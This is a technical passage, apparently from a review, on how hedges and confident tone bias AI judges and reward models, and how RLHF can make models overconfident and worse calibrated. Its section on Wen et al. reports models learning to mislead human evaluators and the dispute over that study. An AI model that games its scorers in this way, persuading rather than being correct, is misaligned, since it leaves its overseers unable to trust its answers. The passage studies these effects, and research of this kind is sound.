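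A value of 0.95 in the second row means that nearly all the verdicts that changed moved towards the surer summary, even if few changed. If only one verdict in 100 changed and it favoured the surer summary, the value would be 1. The first row shows the size of the effect, which was never more than 14 points.

Asking the judges for criteria first made them more susceptible to a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that such a tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency. A detailed rubric may therefore not keep tone from affecting the verdict, though the results lack confidence intervals and cover only summaries and small models.

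Proof before preference succeeds partly because judges using it usually declare ties. Before the attack, they did so on 82% to 94% of pairs, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always declares one gives few verdicts that tone could change. The experiment doesn't show whether the procedure would protect a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

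An AI judge that describes the more assertive summary as sounding more confident is describing the text accurately. Its explanation is misleading only if it presents that confidence as accuracy or precision. A measure of how closely the explanation's wording matches the cue can't distinguish the accurate explanations from the misleading ones.

To find out what influences AI judges, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs. The judges then identified, in separate queries, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. Seven of these attributes concern certainty, including assertiveness, confidence and hedging. For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts its choices from its attribute judgments.

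A positive weight on assertiveness in such a model means that, when the other attributes are equal, the judge tends to choose the answer it rates as more assertive. It does not show that rewriting an answer to sound surer would make the judge choose it, because no one tested rewritten answers. Cao and colleagues stress that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation. Weights on overlapping attributes are especially hard to interpret. For example, hedging could get a positive weight in a judge that penalizes expressions of doubt, if a related attribute such as "uncertainty expression" already accounted for the penalty.

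They found that when two judges chose different winners, the judges still agreed on 83.6% of attribute comparisons, averaged over all attributes, but agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate. Judges evidently find it harder to agree about accuracy than about most other qualities, and a judge that is unsure about accuracy has more reason to rely on something else.

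### Ability or knowledge

Tone misleads more capable judges less often, for two possible reasons. They may give tone less weight, or they may give it similar weight but know the answer more often, so tone seldom decides the outcome. EMBER's pairs can help distinguish these explanations. The fourth column of the table expresses each judge's loss of accuracy as a Bradley–Terry penalty, the amount by which a hedge appears to lower an answer's score. The last column shows how often a hedged answer would win against a plain one if the judge otherwise had no preference.

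| Judge | Both plain | Only the correct answer hedged | Penalty for the hedge | Hedged answer wins an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 1.34 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 0.90 | 29% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 1.10 | 25% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 0.61 | 35% |

The loss of accuracy shrinks by a factor of six, from 30 points for Llama-3-8B to 5 for GPT-4o, but the penalty for hedging shrinks only by about half. Most of GPT-4o's apparent robustness therefore comes from its ability to identify the correct answer. On a pair where it could not do so, an answer would lose about 15 points for hedging instead of 5.

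This calculation assumes that the correct answer leads by the same margin in every pair. Some pairs are easy and others close, so the true penalties are probably larger. The test with the two OpenAI models supports this. A penalty of 1.10 would have cut the stronger model's win rate with Llama-3-70B from 58.6% to 32%, but it fell to 22.8%.

Giving a judge the reference answer doesn't always stop it from penalizing hedged answers. GPT-4o lost 19 points on GPT-4's correct answers when it had the reference answer, but only 5 when it chose between two responses without one. The reference was not the only difference between these tasks. A judge that compares a right answer with a wrong one can mark the right one down for hedging and still choose it, while a judge that must call a single answer correct or incorrect may decide that "I cannot say for certain" is not a correct answer. A developer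 who wants to score only correctness can't rely on a reference answer to remove the effect of tone, and should check how the judge scores hedged answers that match the reference.

Almost all the evidence on the 2026 judges comes from questions they can answer. BSR leaves out every pair that a judge got wrong before the rewrite, and Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently answer nearly all the TruthfulQA questions. The judges' low error rates therefore don't show how much weight they give to tone on questions they can't answer. On those questions, a judge is in much the same position as a reader who has never heard of Port Vila, and may have equally good reason to choose the answer that sounds surer.

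## What training on these scores does to a model's expressed confidence

A model trained on scores that penalise hedges can raise its score by dropping them, without learning anything about the questions. In theory, even a small penalty can remove nearly all hedges. Models tend to express more confidence after preference training, and they are usually worse calibrated. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the scores, because developers change several things at once. Some of it probably comes from tests that give no credit for "I don't know". In a controlled experiment from 2026, further training on a reward model left stated confidence unchanged until the researchers also penalised long answers.

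### How a small penalty removes most hedges

At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds between two answers equal their odds under the starting model times e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model hedges 30% of its answers to a given question, the reward model scores every hedged answer 0.5 below every unhedged one, and τ is 0.1, then the trained model would hedge about 0.3% of its answers to that question.

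odds of a hedge before training: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43
odds at the optimum: 0.43 × e^(−0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.0029
hedging rate at the optimum: about 0.3%

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a mild preference, with raters choosing the unhedged answer only 62% of the time, yet a model trained to the optimum on that gap almost never hedges. The table gives the hedging rate at the optimum for other values. The two smaller penalties roughly match those implied by raters' choices in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues analyzed.

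| Penalty for a hedge | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.3% | almost zero |

The calculation assumes that hedging lowers every answer's score by the same amount and that training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these figures show which way training pushes a model's expressed confidence and how far it could move.

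Accuracy can improve while this happens. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 44% of the time and hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, the rates in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. The reward model's score doesn't depend on correctness and includes only the 0.5 penalty for hedging, again with τ at 0.1.

| Answer | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no hedge | 49.8% | 60.0% |
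| Right, hedged | 6.2% | 0.05% |
| Wrong, no hedge | 33.1% | 39.9% |
| Wrong, hedged | 10.9% | 0.1% |

Accuracy rises from 56% to 60% because the policy now avoids hedged answers, which were wrong more often. But errors without a warning also rise, from 33% to 40% of all answers, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a more general result that drops the assumption of a fixed penalty. It concerns agreement with the user, but the proof covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Applied to hedging, it gives

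change in hedging rate = p(1 − p) · (m_hedged − m_unhedged) / Z

Here p is the starting model's hedging rate, each m is the average of e^(r/τ) over answers of that kind, and Z is the same average over all answers. If the starting model never hedges, p is zero and there are no hedged answers for training to make more or less common. Because the averages use exponentials of the scores, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many low-scoring ones.

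For example, suppose that unhedged answers all score 0. Nine in ten hedged answers score −0.5, but the tenth explains exactly what is uncertain and scores 1. Hedged answers then score 0.35 lower on average. With τ at 1, the hedging rate falls from 30% to 26%. With τ at 0.1, it rises above 99%, because the policy concentrates on the rare hedged answers that score 1. A developer who knows only that hedged answers score lower on average can't be sure whether strong training will make hedging more or less common.

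A reward model can also suppress hedges when the policy isn't trained on its scores. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If every hedged answer scores below every unhedged one, a hedged answer is kept only when all N contain a hedge. With a 30% hedging rate and four answers, that happens 0.8% of the time, however small the gap in score.

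### Models before and after preference training

Early comparisons agree with the theory. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave the same exam questions to three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The first had learned only to predict text, the second had also learned from example responses, and the third had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on a reward model built from raters' choices. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the third did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat version had also learned from example responses.

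Strengtheners became more common even though both raters and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred plain statements. But most of their prompts asked the models to say how certain they were, which made a plain statement a poor response, and that reward model strongly favoured strengtheners over expressions of uncertainty. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI used a different reward model.

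After training, the markers still gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. Across nine deployed models, 53% of answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of hedged answers. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after preference training. The training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training on reward-model scores, in one pair, and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, in the other. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models used a wide range of the scale before preference training but mostly gave high numbers afterwards.

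The researchers then ran PPO themselves on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had not been through RLHF. Across six datasets, PPO generally improved accuracy but raised calibration error and lowered AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding the same amount to every confidence level would raise calibration error without changing AUROC, so the drop in AUROC means the trained models' confidence had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

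This is good evidence that training on a reward model can harm calibration, because both versions of each model had the same training before PPO. The mechanism is less certain. Leng and colleagues had shown that reward models give higher scores to answers with high confidence numbers, but their standard PPO runs used prompts that didn't call for a number, so the reward model would have had few to score. The policies may have learned a more assertive style from ordinary answers and then applied it when stating their confidence as a number.

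More recent models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each cell in the table gives the base version first, then the tuned version in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error of answer probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
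|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The last column looks especially bad partly because the researchers asked for a percentage on each of the four options in turn, and three of the four were wrong. A model that said 100% every time would have an error of 0.75, and the tuned Gemma 3 4B comes close to that. But the base versions were already poorly calibrated when they had to state a percentage, and tuning made them worse.

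Instruction tuning usually combines example responses, preference training and other methods, and this comparison can't separate their effects. The chat format also contributes. When the tuned models saw an answer as their own earlier message, they stated confidence 18 percentage points higher on average than when the same answer came from the user. Tone can't explain that difference, because the wording was identical.

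Some information about confidence seems to survive training even when the model no longer expresses it well. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified patterns in base models' internal activity that correspond to high or low confidence. Adding those patterns to the activity of the tuned versions changed the confidence the tuned models stated, in all three model families tested. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that rescaling an RLHF model's answer probabilities by a single constant corrected most of their miscalibration. This would not have worked if training had erased the difference between likely and unlikely answers.

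If developers published calibration results after each stage of training, they could show which stage makes calibration worse. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that training optimises what the field measures, which generally does not include calibration.

### Credit for guessing

A model can also learn to sound sure from a grader that ignores tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a blind guess at someone's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

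Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 four-choice questions. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and scores 60, while the other guesses, gets about ten right and scores about 70, with about 30 errors. The second model would rank higher on a leaderboard, and a developer who selects or trains models by this score will favour guessing.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, when a base model learns from a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but accuracy-only grading discourages it. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3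 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Grading only for correctness encourages guessing, even if the grader has no tone bias. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Vanuatu and the grader checks only the city. "Maybe Port Vila" gets full marks, so training doesn't push the model to drop the "maybe". But it does reward naming a city over saying "I don't know", even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Making a grader ignore tone would therefore protect hedges but still reward guesses. Giving credit for "I don't know" would discourage guessing, but a scorer could still rate the remaining guesses higher when they are stated without a hedge.

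The two causes can combine. Even when it was given a reference answer, GPT-4o rejected correct answers far more often if they were hedged. A model trained on those judgments would lose points for hedging, even though the developer meant to reward only accuracy.

In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) made the stronger claim that training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Kalai and colleagues argue against accuracy-only evaluation again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The incentive to guess follows arithmetically from the scoring, but how much of the observed overconfidence it causes is unknown. It can't easily explain Leng and colleagues' results, because their standard PPO runs used a reward model built from preferences and no accuracy grade. It could explain part of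 the difference between the base and tuned models in the 2026 comparison. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which counts against blaming preference training for every confident error.

### When a length penalty changes confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment that changed only one part of the training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general prompts for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model. This is apparently one that Fein and colleagues found to penalise hedges heavily. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compared four answers to each prompt and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The penalty for straying from the starting model was weighted at 0.02.

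In some runs, the researchers also penalised long answers:

score used in training = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers ran the training four times with each of three values of λ. They then measured accuracy and stated confidence on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
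|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without a length penalty left confidence and calibration almost unchanged. With the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. The multiple-choice results showed no problem. The researchers conclude that the penalty pushed the policy away from length and towards another feature that reward models score highly, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

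Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, stated confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, which widened the gap between them from 24 to 43 points. The 95% confidence interval for average accuracy across the four runs at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, so those runs may have differed a lot. The smaller changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

The length penalty clearly did harm, but it is less clear that the policy was optimising for confidence. The penalty may instead have damaged the model's recall of facts while the model kept stating about 80% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model favoured higher stated confidence in the trained policy's answers. They also did not measure refusals, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

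They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which is plausible because hedges make a response longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 it lowers the score by roughly 0.7 points, on top of any penalty from the reward model itself. But the experiment measured stated percentages, not hedges, so it can't show whether the length penalty reduced hedging.

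Confidence may have stayed the same at λ = 0, unlike in Leng and colleagues' experiments, because the starting models differed. Leng and colleagues started with models that had not been through RLHF, whereas Meta had already tuned the Llama model for chat, and it was stating 81% confidence with 56% accuracy before the experiment began. Another short round of training might add little to the overconfidence that an earlier round had already produced. The result shows that training on a reward model with a strong hedge penalty doesn't always make a model state higher confidence, even with τ as low as 0.02.

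### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Developers usually check a bias correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after applying it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such check can show whether the correction will remove a bias or move it elsewhere once training begins. The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set but lead to different trained policies.

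Suppose we measure each answer's length, confidence and accuracy, and scale all three to have the same spread. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three. A developer corrects the score by subtracting length, which leaves confidence plus accuracy. The three features are unrelated in the test set, so the corrected score no longer depends on length and the correction appears to have worked.

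In the starting model's answers, however, length may be correlated with the other features. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, a policy that stops favouring length also loses some accuracy. When the features follow a normal distribution, removing the reward for length changes average confidence by −(correlation of length with confidence)/τ. The same formula applies to accuracy. The four cases differ only in their starting models.

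| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Accuracy improved, but confidence moved too |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls slightly | Bias moved elsewhere |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Correction went too far |

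Confidence falls in the second and third cases because longer answers were more confident to begin with. If longer answers contained more hedges, confidence would rise, as it did in the Llama experiment.

The test answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward score are the same in all four cases. Any statistic calculated from them is therefore the same too, even if the developer knows which test answers are correct. Adding more test questions or features doesn't help tell the cases apart, because they differ in the starting model.

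The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also holds only if the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they came from the starting model, a developer could reweight them to estimate the effect of training, although the estimate would be poor if training favoured answers that the starting model rarely gives.

A second theorem shows that it would be enough for a developer to train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare their answers for accuracy and for every other feature that might have changed. This comparison can only detect changes in features that the developer thought to measure. The researchers reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases, and none reported all the necessary evidence.

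They also found a real case in which the two kinds of check gave different results. Across five reward models, a published length correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which training and best-of-N selection compare, the average rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. With the correction, the accuracy of the maths answers selected by one of the reward models fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction for tone could fail in the same way, so training on a reward model that scores hedged answers fairly on a fixed set of pairs may still produce an overconfident policy.

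### More convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training made models better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the tasks. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers had not asked for deception and described the effect as an unintended result of standard training.

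Other researchers later inspected the code and disputed that the training was standard. In the reading task, the reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. When the critics repeated one version of the experiment, the trained policy almost always chose the same answer letter. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

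The critics then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy after training was above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, which is no better than guessing between two answers. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original decline. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming models.

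Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to read a long source. They added that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had never trained or prompted the models to deceive. Both sides agreed that the risk is plausible.

Most of the disagreement is about which situation the experiment represents. The original setup has little bearing on training in which the policy and the scorer can both find the answer, and the critics' results suggest that accuracy can improve substantially there. It is more relevant to questions that neither can settle, where the scorer can reward only persuasiveness. Even then, the persuasion needn't come from tone. Neither group counted confidence markers, and a policy that can't see most of the story can make a wrong answer convincing by inventing a quotation.

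## Scoring correctness with tone held fixed

Developers who want a score to depend only on correctness can try to remove the effect of tone in four ways: rewrite answers before scoring them, train the reward model on rewritten pairs, estimate the effect of tone statistically and subtract it, or delete a "hedging direction" from the reward model's internal activations. When Fein and colleagues tested deletion, it cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to roughly zero without lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark, but a similar edit for confidence labels made two of the five reward models much worse. The evidence for the other three methods is mostly about length, formatting or style in general. All four methods can go wrong when the uncertainty is part of what the answer claims.

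### Measuring tone invariance

A scorer r is tone invariant if, for every question x and answer y,

r(x, y_plain) = r(x, y_strengthener) = r(x, y_hedge)

where the three versions make the same claim and differ only in their confidence markers. Real scorers don't meet this condition exactly, so developers need to measure how far they miss it. One measure is the average change in score when only the markers change. The other is the reversal rate, which JudgeBiasBench also uses: the share of correctly ranked pairs that become wrong after such a change.

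Suppose the two-feature scorer, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1.2 for a hedge, also subtracts 0.4 for a strengthener.

| | Plain | Strengthener | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Vila | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Luganville | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

A hedge lowers the score by 1.2 points on average, and a strengthener lowers it by 0.4. Eight of the nine tone combinations include at least one answer that isn't plain. Only one of these, hedged Port Vila against plain Luganville, reverses the ranking, so the reversal rate is 1 in 8. If the scorer were worse at identifying the capital and gave only 0.3 points for being correct, the average changes would stay the same, but three of the eight pairs would reverse. A developer needs both measures because the reversal rate also depends on how well the scorer can tell correct answers from wrong ones on the subject.

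It is better to report how a hedge changes scores separately for right and wrong answers, because an average over both can hide large effects. If a hedge lowered the score of every right answer by 1 and raised the score of every wrong answer by 1, the average change across equal numbers of each would be zero. Reward models also score on different scales. On RewardBench 2, better answers outscored worse ones by an average of 10.7 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points with AllenAI-Llama-8B, so losing one point for a hedge matters much more in the second model.

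Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that a language model asked to rewrite a text to change one attribute often changes others, for example by correcting typos, and the reward model may react to those changes too. Suppose that any rewriting adds 0.5 to the score by tidying the text. If we start from the hedged Port Vila answer, which scores −0.2, its plain rewrite scores 1.5 instead of 1.0, so hedging appears to lower the score by 1.7 points. If we start from the plain answer, which scores 1.0, its hedged rewrite scores 0.3 instead of −0.2, so hedging appears to lower the score by only 0.7.

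Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the hedge = r(plain rewrite) − r(plain rewrite, rewritten again with a hedge)
= 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2

Both texts have now been tidied, so the extra 0.5 cancels out. This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. Hedges may break the first condition, because removing a long caveat can also remove useful advice to check a source, and adding "maybe" afterwards doesn't restore that advice.

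Reber and colleagues distinguish between removing an attribute from answers that have it and adding it to answers that don't, because the two effects can differ greatly. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to plain answers, including answers to primary-school sums. Removing hedges that models wrote themselves, which are probably more common on hard questions, could have a smaller or larger effect.

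### When a hedge is part of the claim

If a drug gives one patient in 50 a headache, "This drug may cause headaches" is true and "This drug causes headaches" is misleading at best. Deleting "may" can therefore make a true answer false, and a scorer that treats the two sentences as equivalent makes a factual mistake.

One way to separate the two kinds of hedge is to imagine a speaker who knows everything currently knowable about the subject. A correctness score should ignore any hedge this speaker would drop, because it expresses doubt about the answer. Hedges the speaker would keep describe the world, so they are part of the content.

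| Statement | Would a fully informed speaker keep the hedge? | Treat it as |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Vanuatu may be Port Vila. | No | Tone |
| This drug may cause headaches. | Yes, if it affects only some patients | Content |
| The Cubs will probably win tonight. | Yes, if they are favourites | Content |
| It is unclear whether the treatment works. | Yes, if the trials conflict | Content |

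The word "may" appears in both categories, so a word list can't separate them. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes "may", "could", "likely", "unclear" and any word that begins with "appear". Using this list would count "appears" as a hedge in "a rash appears within two days", which expresses no doubt.

Some hedges also contain a denial. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a prompt for extracting hedges, and its examples include "unlikely" and "doubt that". Deleting the hedge from "It is unlikely that Luganville is the capital" leaves "Luganville is the capital", which is the opposite claim. A correct rewrite would be "Luganville is not the capital".

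Sometimes the text doesn't show whether a hedge is part of the claim or only expresses the writer's uncertainty. Someone who says "this drug may cause headaches" might know that it affects a few patients, or might not have read the trials. It is safer to keep the hedge in such cases, because a leftover hedge causes some tone bias, but a wrong deletion changes what the answer says. A developer can also check a deletion by asking whether the original could be true while the rewrite is false. "This drug may cause headaches" could be true while "this drug causes headaches" is false, but "maybe Port Vila" and "Port Vila" name the same city, so they are either both right or both wrong.

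### Rewriting answers before scoring

A developer can warn an AI judge about tone in its prompt, which helped some judges, but an ordinary reward model doesn't follow instructions about how to score. The simplest alternative is to give a language model the question and the answer, have it remove the markers of doubt and certainty, and score the plain version. All three Port Vila answers then become "The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" and score 1.0, and all three Luganville answers score 0.

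Removing the markers works best in two steps, with a model listing them first so that someone can check the list. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* asks for phrases that would fit into a sentence on any topic, and excludes anything that mentions a date, a knowledge base or historical records. Under that rule, "I'm not sure, but maybe" counts as a marker and is removed, while "according to records from 1980" stays in the answer.

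The developer could instead score all three versions and average them:

r_avg(x, y) = [r(x, y_plain) + r(x, y_strengthener) + r(x, y_hedge)] / 3

This gives (1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.47 for Port Vila and (0 − 0.4 − 1.2)/3 ≈ −0.53 for Luganville. The gap is again 1.0, regardless of each answer's original tone. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) contains a prompt that could produce the versions. The prompt includes an answer and a set of target hedges, each with an estimate of how confident it sounds, and instructs a language model to rewrite the answer to match the hedges' confidence without changing its meaning.

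Averaging takes three scoring runs per answer and isn't always better. Suppose the scorer subtracts 1.2 for a hedge on Port Vila but only 0.2 for a hedge on Luganville. The average for Luganville becomes −0.2, and the gap between the two cities' averages shrinks to 0.67, while the gap between the plain versions stays at 1.0. The averaged score doesn't depend on the original tone, but the scorer's uneven reaction to hedges still affects it. Scoring only the plain version avoids this, but averaging makes more sense if the scorer reacts oddly to plain text.

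Both approaches depend on the rewriter, which may correct a wrong answer while changing its tone. A model asked to turn "maybe Luganville" into a plain statement might write "Port Vila", and the wrong answer would then be scored as correct. Checking that the city is the same before and after the rewrite would catch this. The rewriter may also leave in confident wording that contains no marker, such as "as any map of Vanuatu shows".

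Removing hedges before scoring, even perfectly, gives the policy no reason to hedge accurately, because it gets the same score whether it hedges every answer or none. If errors instead go unpenalized when hedged, the policy has a reason to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against this by allowing a number of hedges that depends on the caption's length, then multiplying the reward by e^(−0.1) for each extra one. One extra hedge leaves about 90% of the reward, and five leave about 61%. The formula doesn't account for whether the doubt was justified, so it limits excessive hedging but doesn't encourage accurate hedging. Leng and colleagues' training method, PPO-C, also removes stated confidence before scoring, but then uses that confidence to adjust the reward.

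### Training on rewritten pairs

Rewriting every answer during training takes a lot of compute, so developers may prefer a reward model that has already learned to ignore tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, Crome, that adds two kinds of answer pair to ordinary preference data. In the first, a language model makes an answer better or worse in a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labelled the winner. In the second, two existing answers are placed under an unrelated question and labelled a tie.

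For example, plain Luganville and hedged Port Vila might appear under "How do I descale a kettle?" Neither answers the question, so neither deserves a higher score. The training penalty for a tied pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. It has the same effect as telling the reward model that raters split evenly. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. If the model still subtracts 1.2 for the hedge, the penalty is 0.86, and training reduces the gap.

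Using unrelated questions avoids rewriting answers for tone, so no one has to decide which hedges are part of the content. But a reward model could learn to ignore hedges only when an answer is off topic. A more direct approach would label the plain and hedged versions of the Port Vila answer as a tie under the original question. Srivastava and colleagues tried a similar idea with paraphrases and warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Labeling plain and hedged answers as ties would have the same weakness, because a tie between "may cause" and "causes" would teach the reward model to ignore a factual difference.

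Crome raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, which compares two answers at once, from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 72.7% on reWordBench. reWordBench makes edits that should not change which answer is better. They include extra quotation marks, typos, paraphrases and irrelevant text, but none of these is meant to change how sure an answer sounds. These results show that the reward model became less sensitive to superficial changes in general, but they don't measure how much it still penalises hedges.

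Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but give less weight to those in which the reward model seems to rely on superficial features. Before training, simple rules create edited versions of the chosen answer with less formatting, less repetition or a more neutral tone. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions against the same rejected answer. If m is its lead over the rejected answer before an edit and m′ its lead afterwards, then

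sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits with m′ < 0)
weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Suppose "I'm certain it's Port Vila" leads plain Luganville by 0.9, and a neutral version leads by 0.5. The sensitivity is 0.4, and the pair counts for 60% of its usual weight. If the lead falls from 0.3 to −0.1 and μ is 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the weight is 0.1.

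The second term counts every edited answer that loses, even if the original also lost. A pair that the reward model gets wrong only because it hasn't learned the capital would therefore be given less weight, although it might be useful for training.

DynaCF raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, and from 72.2% to 74.2% for one based on Qwen3-8B. The gains were larger on the hard part of the benchmark, where superficial cues are less reliable. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model scored 66.4% overall, worse than with no reweighting, which suggests that the features a reward model relies on change as it learns.

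None of these results isolates the effect of confidence, because the tone edit replaces flattering and formulaic phrases as well as confident ones, and the benchmarks measure the combined effect of all the edits. The method also seems poorly suited to hedges, because it edits only the chosen answer. When a plain answer is chosen over a hedged one, it has no confident phrase to remove, so the tone edit wouldn't reduce that pair's weight, even though a reward model learns to penalise hedges from such pairs.

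The automatic checks on the edits also do little to protect meaning. For ordinary text, an edited answer must share at least 55% of its words with the original. "This drug may cause headaches" and "This drug will cause headaches" share 80%, even though they make different claims.

### Adding markers to the regression

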